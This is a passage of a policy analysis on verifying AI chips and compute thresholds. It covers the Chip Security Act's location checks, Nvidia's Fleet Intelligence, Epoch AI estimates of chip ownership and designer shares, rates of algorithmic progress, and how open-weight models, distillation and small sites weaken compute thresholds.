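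The feasibility objection has grown weaker. It applies much more strongly to a flexHEG, which nobody has built, than to an exchange of timed messages, which researchers have already demonstrated on H100s. James Petrie, who helped design the flexHEG, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the necessary keys are already inside its processors. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Infobae reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. The Act also lets Commerce fall back on audits if location checks prove unreliable.

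A successful demonstration is still far from a service that works on millions of chips against people paid to defeat it. Senator Cotton's office, which is responsible for the Senate version, concedes that "no tool is foolproof". The industry's request for independent testing is therefore reasonable, and the Act partly meets it by requiring Commerce to consult engineers first and to review the mechanisms again after two years. The disagreement is mostly about whether testing should come before or after Congress makes the requirement binding.

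Foreign customers might also lose confidence in American chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that a badly designed law could damage the trust that US dominance of the chip market depends on. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would look like American control over other countries' AI systems. Buyers who saw it that way might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and Chinese officials have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips.

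Better engineering would not answer this objection, because a customer who believes the mechanism reports only a location might still resent having to report it to Washington. Customers' reactions will depend largely on what they get in return. Six companies that support the Act told congressional leaders in June that stronger checks would bring "faster export approvals" and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. If they are right, many buyers will probably accept the tracking. But if BIS uses it mainly to refuse more licences, buyers will bear the burden without any benefit, and the industry's warning will seem more justified.

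### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia was developing a product that performs location checks while its trade association was calling such checks potentially infeasible. The company introduced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 to help customers monitor large numbers of chips, and made it generally available in May 2026.

The customer installs a program on its servers that reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program works on Nvidia's last three generations of AI chips, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, also support attestation in this system. The H100 belongs to the oldest of the three. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report that reply times to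 Nvidia's servers can indicate which country a chip is in.

Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a chip. When Nvidia released it, Jacobs judged it a weak defence against smuggling because operators could choose not to install it (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

Nvidia has since taken that choice away from some of them. In November it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the program if they want to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced a requirement for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify the identity and location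 of some of these companies' chips for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not given a starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not explained what will happen to customers that do not comply.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million leading AI chips from several makers, measured in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's figure includes only its own processors and isn't adjusted for speed, but coverage would be roughly 0.5% if each processor equalled one H100. Even if they were all B200s, which have about 2.3 times the processing speed of an H100, coverage would be only 1.1%. Tencent's lease from Oracle is about as large as the tool's worldwide coverage.

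The new requirement should raise that figure, perhaps quickly, because Nvidia can refuse to supply customers who object. Ammann and Dalrymple want this kind of bargain, and here a private company sets the terms. But Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the program, which runs on servers the customer controls. The evidence may satisfy an American auditor who can also visit the site, but a rival government would have no reason to accept it, because it would have to trust both Nvidia and Nvidia's customer.

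Fleet Intelligence, or any mechanism that the Chip Security Act is likely to require, can help someone find a diverted chip but can't stop people from using it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before it could connect. That would bring American law much closer to the flexHEG design. It would also let the licensing authority switch chips off, and Nvidia has spent the past year assuring foreign customers that its chips contain no mechanism for doing that.

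## Whether ownership and manufacture of AI chips are spreading

A law like the Chip Security Act works through the companies that sell AI chips, and most checks on how someone uses a chip require its owner's cooperation. If the number of designers and owners were rising fast, a verifier would have to deal with more companies every year. The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which separately estimates how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them. The largest owners hold a growing share of the world's AI compute, but the amount everyone else owns has also multiplied.

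### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These companies are called hyperscalers because they build data centres on the largest scale. Google alone had computing power equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

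| Owner at the end of 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 | 71% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1 | about 5% |
| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 | 17% |

The last row covers dozens of smaller neoclouds, companies such as Tesla, and chips whose owners nobody has traced.

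Epoch AI produces these estimates by dividing the number of chips each maker sold among buyers. Nvidia's chips are the hardest to assign because its customers are the most varied. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much comes from each. Their figures for 2024 imply that about 21% came from Microsoft and 11% from Meta. Epoch AI compares such figures with each company's capital spending. A constant 11% would have meant that Meta spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during 2025, which seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

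They also allow for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than other customers, each dollar buys them

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average price would suggest. With h at 0.5 and d between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more. By this method the five own about 60% of Nvidia's compute. Their share of all compute is higher because Google and Amazon also owned all the chips they designed for themselves.

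Hyperscalers almost certainly own most compute, because an error of five percentage points in their share of Nvidia's chips would change their share of all compute by only about three points. The eight-point rise is less certain, because analysts' estimates mostly cover 2024 and the researchers had to extend them back to 2023 and forward through 2025. But part of the rise doesn't depend on these estimates. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures, chips designed by Google and Amazon rose from about 18% of all compute sold by March 2024 to 26% by September 2025.

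Calling one company the "owner" can also oversimplify the arrangement. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the computing equipment, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or partly own the site, and OpenAI uses the chips. A chip registry that listed only one company would omit three others that an inspector might need to talk to.

### A smaller share of a much larger total

AI compute can spread even as the hyperscalers' share rises, because the world total grew so fast that everyone else also ended up with far more compute. Quarterly sales add up to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by March 2024, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025.

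| Millions of H100-equivalents | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 2.5 | 20 | 8-fold |
| Five hyperscalers | 1.6 | 14.2 | 9-fold |
| Everyone else | 0.9 | 5.8 | 6-fold |
| Everyone else's share | 37% | 29% | |

A separate calculation gives the same answer. Epoch AI's fitted trend for 2022 to 2025 is growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Over seven quarters, compute outside the five would have grown by

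3.3^1.75 × (29/37) ≈ 6.3.

The sales data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, so the starting total is slightly too low. If the missing chips raised it by 10%, the growth would still be about 5.7-fold. The table also includes some chips that had been sold but not yet installed, so perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

Agreements with five companies would cover a larger share of the world's AI compute than they would have two years earlier, which extends a verifier's reach. But a violator needs only enough chips for one training run, and the compute outside those five companies has grown. If every chip worked at full speed, that compute could have supported at most about 240 simultaneous 30-day training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2024, and about 1,500 by the end of 2025. To keep that number from rising, everyone else's share would have had to fall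 from 37% to below 5%.

These are upper limits, because nobody could gather all those chips together. CoreWeave, an American public company that reports its power capacity to investors, alone owns about a seventh of them. The data show that other owners hold more compute, but not how many such owners there are. A verifier would need only a few more agreements if the extra chips went mostly to CoreWeave and a few similar companies, but would have a much harder task if they went to hundreds of small firms.

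The amount of new compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 during the rush that followed ChatGPT, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Even at the slower rate, everyone else's share would have to shrink by 60% a year to stop their holdings from growing. H100-equivalents may also understate how much AI work the chips can do, since they measure only processing speed. Capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year while processing speed grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

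### Owners and users

Two leading AI developers own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models.

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
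| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own sites in Memphis |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies don't disclose how they divide their chips between AI research and other work. Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of all the compute sold. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos and advertisements, running open-weight models, and serving smaller developers. Many of those chips could also train a large model.

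Renting makes some of a verifier's work easier. OpenAI and Anthropic together used nearly 3 million H100-equivalents, and an inspector could have reached most of that compute through five cloud companies. A cloud company already knows who pays for its chips. A verification mechanism in Google's data centres would cover Google's own researchers and many of Anthropic's training runs. Rental relationships also tend to last, since OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

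But a list of owners would not show who is training a model. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days at full speed. A registry of chips and their owners would not have recorded that a different company now controlled what the chips did. The registry would also need to record large rentals, or the chips would have to report their workloads.

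Customers also spread their business across cloud companies. OpenAI has added Amazon and Google to its original suppliers, so no single cloud company sees all of its compute. A rule that applied to a developer's total compute would require the cloud companies to send their records to one place, and both they and their customers might be reluctant to share them. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it, so Anthropic has good reason to want a verifier, rather than Google, to read any report on its training.

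Use of compute is probably becoming more concentrated as well. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and that their compute grows 33% faster each year than the world's. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The two companies are unlikely to reach 80% without a huge increase in investment, but the trend is evidence against frontier development spreading to many more organisations in the next year or two.

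### How many designers would have to take part

Nvidia's share of new AI compute stayed between 61% and 65% in every quarter from the start of 2024 to September 2025, the last month with complete sales data. Google's share grew, and Amazon's, AMD's and Huawei's fell. The last column below shows how much new compute a mechanism would cover if the designers adopted it in order of size.

| Designer | Share of new compute, first quarter of 2024 | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Running total |
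|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62% | 61% | 61% |
| Google | 13% | 20% | 81% |
| Amazon | 14% | 10% | 91% |
| AMD | 6% | 5% | 97% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% | 100% |

Two companies would therefore be enough to cover about 80% of new compute, and three about 90%. Adding AMD as a fourth would bring the total to 97%, all from designers under American jurisdiction. Amazon's figures are the most speculative, but even if they were wrong by half, the four companies would still supply nearly all new compute outside China.

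The count leaves out a few small programmes. Meta and Microsoft also design their own AI chips, though Epoch AI judges that they make far fewer than Google or Amazon. In September 2026, CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that the chip company Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom is also making more custom chips for Meta.

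More companies are designing chips, but several of them depend on the same partner. Broadcom has long helped Google develop its chips, and Amazon gets outside help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. If Broadcom built a verification mechanism for one customer, it could probably adapt it for others. O'Gara and colleagues' warning against designing only for Nvidia's products still holds, since a mechanism that didn't cover Google's and Amazon's chips would miss 30% of new compute.

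Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about two and a half times as much as a year earlier. If total new compute grew at its recent rate over that year, Google-designed chips still make up around 20% of it.

### What China can make

Huawei accounts for only 3% of new compute, but no American law can require a verification mechanism in its chips, almost all of which went to Chinese customers. Its output in one quarter of 2025 was about 130,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 34 simultaneous month-long training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each if the chips ran at full speed. Whether China would agree to fit its own mechanisms is a separate question.

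Several forecasts suggest that Huawei's share will shrink. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would have only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The think tank chose generous numbers, and its figure for 2025 was double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei shipped about 800,000 chips that year, so the forecast may be less generous than it looked. However, Epoch AI warns readers not to take its uncertainty ranges for Huawei too literally.

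Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar figure for 2026, with Huawei producing less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects the share to fall to around 1% by 2028 unless Huawei can obtain foreign high-bandwidth memory, its main bottleneck. It expects Nvidia by then to have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 100 to one. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

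The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about the processors. It conservatively estimates that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes them, will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. This is consistent with the other forecasts, because a die is of little use for AI without memory, but China's output could rise quickly if the memory shortage ended. A verifier that relied on the shortage would need to watch China's memory factories at least as closely as its processor factories.

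Here too, a quantity can grow while its share falls. Nvidia sold about 6 million H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2025, or about 8 million at an annual rate. If its output grew 2.5-fold a year, 1% of its 2028 output would be more than a million H100-equivalents, about twice what Huawei produced in 2025. Huawei forecast $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

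Estimates of how much compute China has depend on what they count. Chinese companies' share of just over 5% includes Huawei's chips and legal imports but not smuggled chips, which would add between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Epoch AI used customs and production records to calculate in October 2026 that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

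### National compute programmes

If 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, all other countries have about 18%. Many of their governments want more. Nvidia calls this market "sovereign AI", a loose marketing term for projects meant to increase a country's AI capabilities or independence. Such projects brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. If these customers got as much compute per dollar as other customers, they bought about 900,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months of the year, more than Huawei made in all of 2025.

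Governments usually promote these projects but leave ownership to companies, many of them local neoclouds. Nvidia says the demand comes mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. No Gulf state is on that list, but Gulf investment matters to the AI industry. In April 2026, Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt it.

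This kind of spread affects whose consent a verifier needs more than it affects the verifier's ability to count chips. A neocloud in France may buy the same Nvidia chips as one in Texas, and Nvidia will have a record of both sales. But French law governs the data centre in France, and the French government may have supported it to reduce dependence on other countries. An agreement that covered only the United States and China would leave such sites open to anyone who could rent them.

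Public programmes have not reversed the dominance of private companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities held a falling share of the computing power in large AI clusters. According to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles by May 2025. In those data, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China 15%. The earlier study counted known clusters while the later one followed trade, so the difference from the October 2026 figures is not evidence of a Chinese decline.

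### Signs of change since the end of 2025

The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and there are hints that the hyperscalers' share may have peaked. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the five hyperscalers. Nvidia also invests in neoclouds, partly to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market.

Anthropic is becoming a large owner of AI chips. It has ordered $21 billion of Google-designed chips, which Broadcom will supply directly. Broadcom aims to supply one gigawatt of them in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, these would equal about 1.4 million H100s, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. This would spread ownership, but only to a company that any verifier would already be watching.

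So far, the evidence that AI compute is spreading is strongest for the amount outside the largest companies and the number of countries that want their own. The evidence is weak for control of the frontier, where a few developers rent from a few clouds and four American designers supply nearly all the chips outside China. A verifier could cover a lot of AI compute by starting with those companies, but it would at first miss several million H100-equivalents. That gap is a modest problem if a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips, but a serious one if it needs a few hundred.

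## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Algorithmic progress, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, largely determines how long a dangerous model will continue to need 100,000 chips. Better model designs, training methods and data all contribute to it. Estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. A compute threshold could keep covering a capability for several years at the low end of that range, but might fail within months at the high end.

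### What each estimate measured

By the usual estimate, the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It excludes the later training that produces today's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

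To cover a wider range of abilities, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in one family share a recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing them gives k. It averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

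e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply falls of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain why. Their full range for k is 1 to 50.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also drafted the treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), MIRI's Aaron Scher identified the model that reached each score on a benchmark index with the least training compute, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

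Much of the difference arises because Scher set out to measure how quickly others catch up with a capability that somebody has already demonstrated. Followers know that the goal is achievable, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded models known to have learned from a larger one, while Scher included them. Scher's measure is more relevant to a rule meant to contain an existing capability, while progress at the frontier matters more for a treaty meant to prevent something nobody has built yet.

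Scher's method is also sensitive to unusual models. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach one score level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute. That score level implied a fall of almost 30,000-fold a year, though Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. But when he removed Grok 3 and another model that a critic had questioned, the higher estimate fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic later forecast a 13-fold fall over the next year for one score level. A similar calculation by Ho and colleagues on a different capability scale gave a fall of about tenfold, with a range of 2 to 400.

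Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and they may tune newer models to the benchmarks. His 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, and correcting that could greatly lower or raise the estimated rate of progress.

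*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three of the lower estimates: the eight-month halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold fall from a study of prices. These support each other less than they seem to, because the third concerns the cost of running models. For catching up with an existing capability, sixfold to sixteenfold seems a more reasonable planning range than threefold, though nobody can rule out a rate well outside it.

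### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP today and the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year. It will need only T FLOP after

t = ln(C/T) / ln g years.

The table applies this to a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP. The column headings also show how many H100s running at full speed would do each amount of computation in 30 days.

| Fall per year | Years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP (3,860 H100s) | Years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (386 H100s) | Years to reach 10²² FLOP (4 H100s) |
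|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at the slowest of these rates, a run that needs one of the world's larger clusters today would need a few hundred chips in about four years. The paper warns that rules on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough.

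The price of a given capability falls faster than the compute it needs, because chips improve too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the gain in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that lowers the price 4.5-fold a year. A hundredfold fall in price would then take 3.1 years, instead of 4.2 with algorithmic gains alone.

### Two assumptions behind the calculation

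The formula assumes progress is steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer accounted for 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale. Between such changes, researchers made mostly small refinements. A threshold might therefore hold longer than the table predicts and then fail suddenly.

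AI systems that do research could also speed up progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model in which more capable AI makes research more productive and the total stock of compute doubles every six months. With development at full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These figures follow from the model's assumptions rather than from observations. They concern progress at the frontier, but faster research would presumably also lower the compute needed for older capabilities.

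The other assumption, that efficiency improves equally for training runs of every size, looks doubtful. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that gains over ten years might be only about 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with the 22,000-fold that a constant rate implies. If so, part of the measured progress comes from using a few good designs at larger and larger scales, and someone with a small cluster would benefit much less.

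If so, the compute needed for a capability falls more slowly as it approaches the size of a small run. If the rate declined steadily from sixfold a year at 10²⁶ FLOP to threefold at 10²⁴, for example, the hundredfold fall would take about 3.2 years instead of 2.6. That would help a regulator but would not change the basic problem. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large.

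*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because developers kept making their runs larger. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might instead concentrate on getting more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A treaty that held every run below 10²⁴ FLOP could then encourage the progress most likely to undermine it, which helps explain why MIRI's draft also restricts research.

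### Published models and consumer hardware

Many people never need to train a model, because they can download one. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, up from three months in its previous study. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better. If it had required the open model to score higher, the gap would have been six months.

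The true gap is probably larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones that their developers can prepare for, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If that applied to Epoch AI's figure, the gap would be seven or eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on a different public index.

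For cyberattacks, the evidence also suggests a gap of months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. A few months can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models.

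Smaller open-weight models run on gaming hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still Epoch's latest measurement for consumer cards. Epoch warns that the lag in practical use may be longer, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

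A newer forecast implies a slower spread. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that the same card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called this conservative. Since GLM-5.2 roughly matches closed models from November 2025 to March 2026, that would put consumer hardware about two years behind the frontier. This is one speaker's prediction, but even two years is short compared with the time some defences would take to build.

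A check on training chips happens only once, so everyone who later downloads a published model avoids it. Many will run it on consumer graphics cards that no chip registry lists and no proposed mechanism covers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can also easily bypass an open model's safeguards because nobody controls access to it. To prevent this through verification, a government would have to require the checks before publication, and it could not undo a mistake afterwards.

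### Copying a model from its outputs

A developer can also lose much of its lead while keeping its parameters secret, because others can use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. A rule that counted only the smaller model's training would miss the compute used to train the larger one, and so record about a thirtieth of the total.

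Distillation is a serious weakness for a threshold that some developers may lawfully exceed. A company with permission to train at 10²⁶ FLOP might sell access to its model, and a customer could use the model's answers to train a similar one while staying below the threshold. Checks on the customer's chips would correctly show a small training run. Cloud companies and developers can watch for this use or cut off a customer, but that controls access rather than training chips. A global cap is less vulnerable because distillation alone does not take anyone beyond the best existing model.

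Distillation probably does not explain all of the measured progress. Ho and colleagues (2025) still found a sixfold fall after excluding models known to be distilled. Some distilled models may have remained in the sample, though, because developers do not always say how they trained a model.

### Compute spent when a model runs

Developers can also replace some training compute with compute used to run the model, which a training threshold does not count. They can train a smaller reasoning model and let it work longer on each answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its much larger predecessor, Qwen2.5-72B, about 7.5 months later with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which would amount to a 40-fold fall each year. But Scher also found that the newer model cost more to use because it generated far more text to reach each answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute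 had shifted to running the model.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Individual tasks can already be cheap. According to Epoch AI, its researchers used GLM-5.3 in October 2026 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack. A verifier watching large clusters would have no reason to notice a job of that size.

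Verifying the chips that run models could cover some of what a training threshold misses, but only for large-scale use, such as thousands of copies of an advanced model working together for weeks. Users at that scale mostly rely on the same large data centres that a verifier would monitor for training.

### What leading developers gain from the same progress

Developers with more chips keep their advantage as efficiency improves. *From AGI to ASI* compares better algorithms to enlarging every existing stock of hardware. Better algorithms, better chips and higher spending together increase the effective compute behind leading models about tenfold a year. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a developer with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of 200,000 more, while one with 100 chips gains the equivalent of 200 more. Methods that work best at large scale would widen the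 difference.

Past progress also suggests that developers with more compute have an advantage. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that growth in compute had contributed even more to language models' performance than better algorithms had. *The Price of Progress* reports that much of the recent improvement on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Large developers can also run more experiments. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so a developer with 100 times as much compute would progress ten times as fast from the same starting point.

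Whichever estimate of algorithmic progress is right, a verifier that covers the largest clusters will therefore probably still see new capabilities when they first appear, but not their later spread to smaller developers.

### Fixed, scheduled and capability-based thresholds

How long a fixed threshold stays useful depends on its margin of safety. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the threshold is 10²⁵, the compute needed would fall to the threshold in 2.1 years if it fell threefold a year, or in ten months if it fell sixteenfold a year. Developers could then reach the capability without crossing the threshold. A fixed number is simple to write into law, but a legislature might need longer than ten months to change it.

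Lowering the threshold on a schedule extends its life if the schedule is about right. With a margin of m, a threshold that falls by a factor of s each year and a requirement that falls by a faster factor g, the margin runs out after

ln m / ln(g/s) years.

If the limit is cut threefold each year but the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold, a tenfold margin lasts 3.3 years. If the compute needed falls sixteenfold, the margin lasts 1.4 years. Cutting the limit faster is safer but takes more inspection. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, three years of threefold cuts would bring the limit down to what 143 H100s can do in a month, while sixfold cuts would bring it down to what 18 can do. If the compute needed fell only threefold each year, the second limit would be eight times stricter than necessary, and inspectors would have to check many small users for little benefit.

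A threshold tied to capability, like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, does not require guessing the rate in advance. Their expert panel would always be somewhat late in lowering the limit, because it could react only to models it had tested. If the panel took six months to act, the compute needed could fall 1.7-fold at the slow rate and fourfold at the rate of sixteenfold per year, so the limit would need at least that much margin.

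The panel would also need to know how much compute went into each model, which outside researchers often have to guess. Verification could help by replacing those guesses with signed reports from the chips for every monitored run. The reports would have to identify any larger model that supplied training data. Otherwise, when a model needed little compute because it learned from a larger one, the panel could mistake this for a breakthrough in training and lower the limit for everyone.

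## Whether small and undeclared sites can be used and found

Signed reports from chips help a verifier only with the chips it knows about. As long as a dangerous model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, an undeclared site is hard to overlook. As the compute needed for a capability falls, smaller sites begin to matter, as do groups of sites working together over a network. Start-ups and volunteers have already trained models across such groups in public, though with less than a hundredth of the compute used for a leading model. Finding undeclared sites is probably harder for a verifier than checking declared chips, because the methods that reveal large data centres work poorly on small ones.

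### A few large sites or many small contributors

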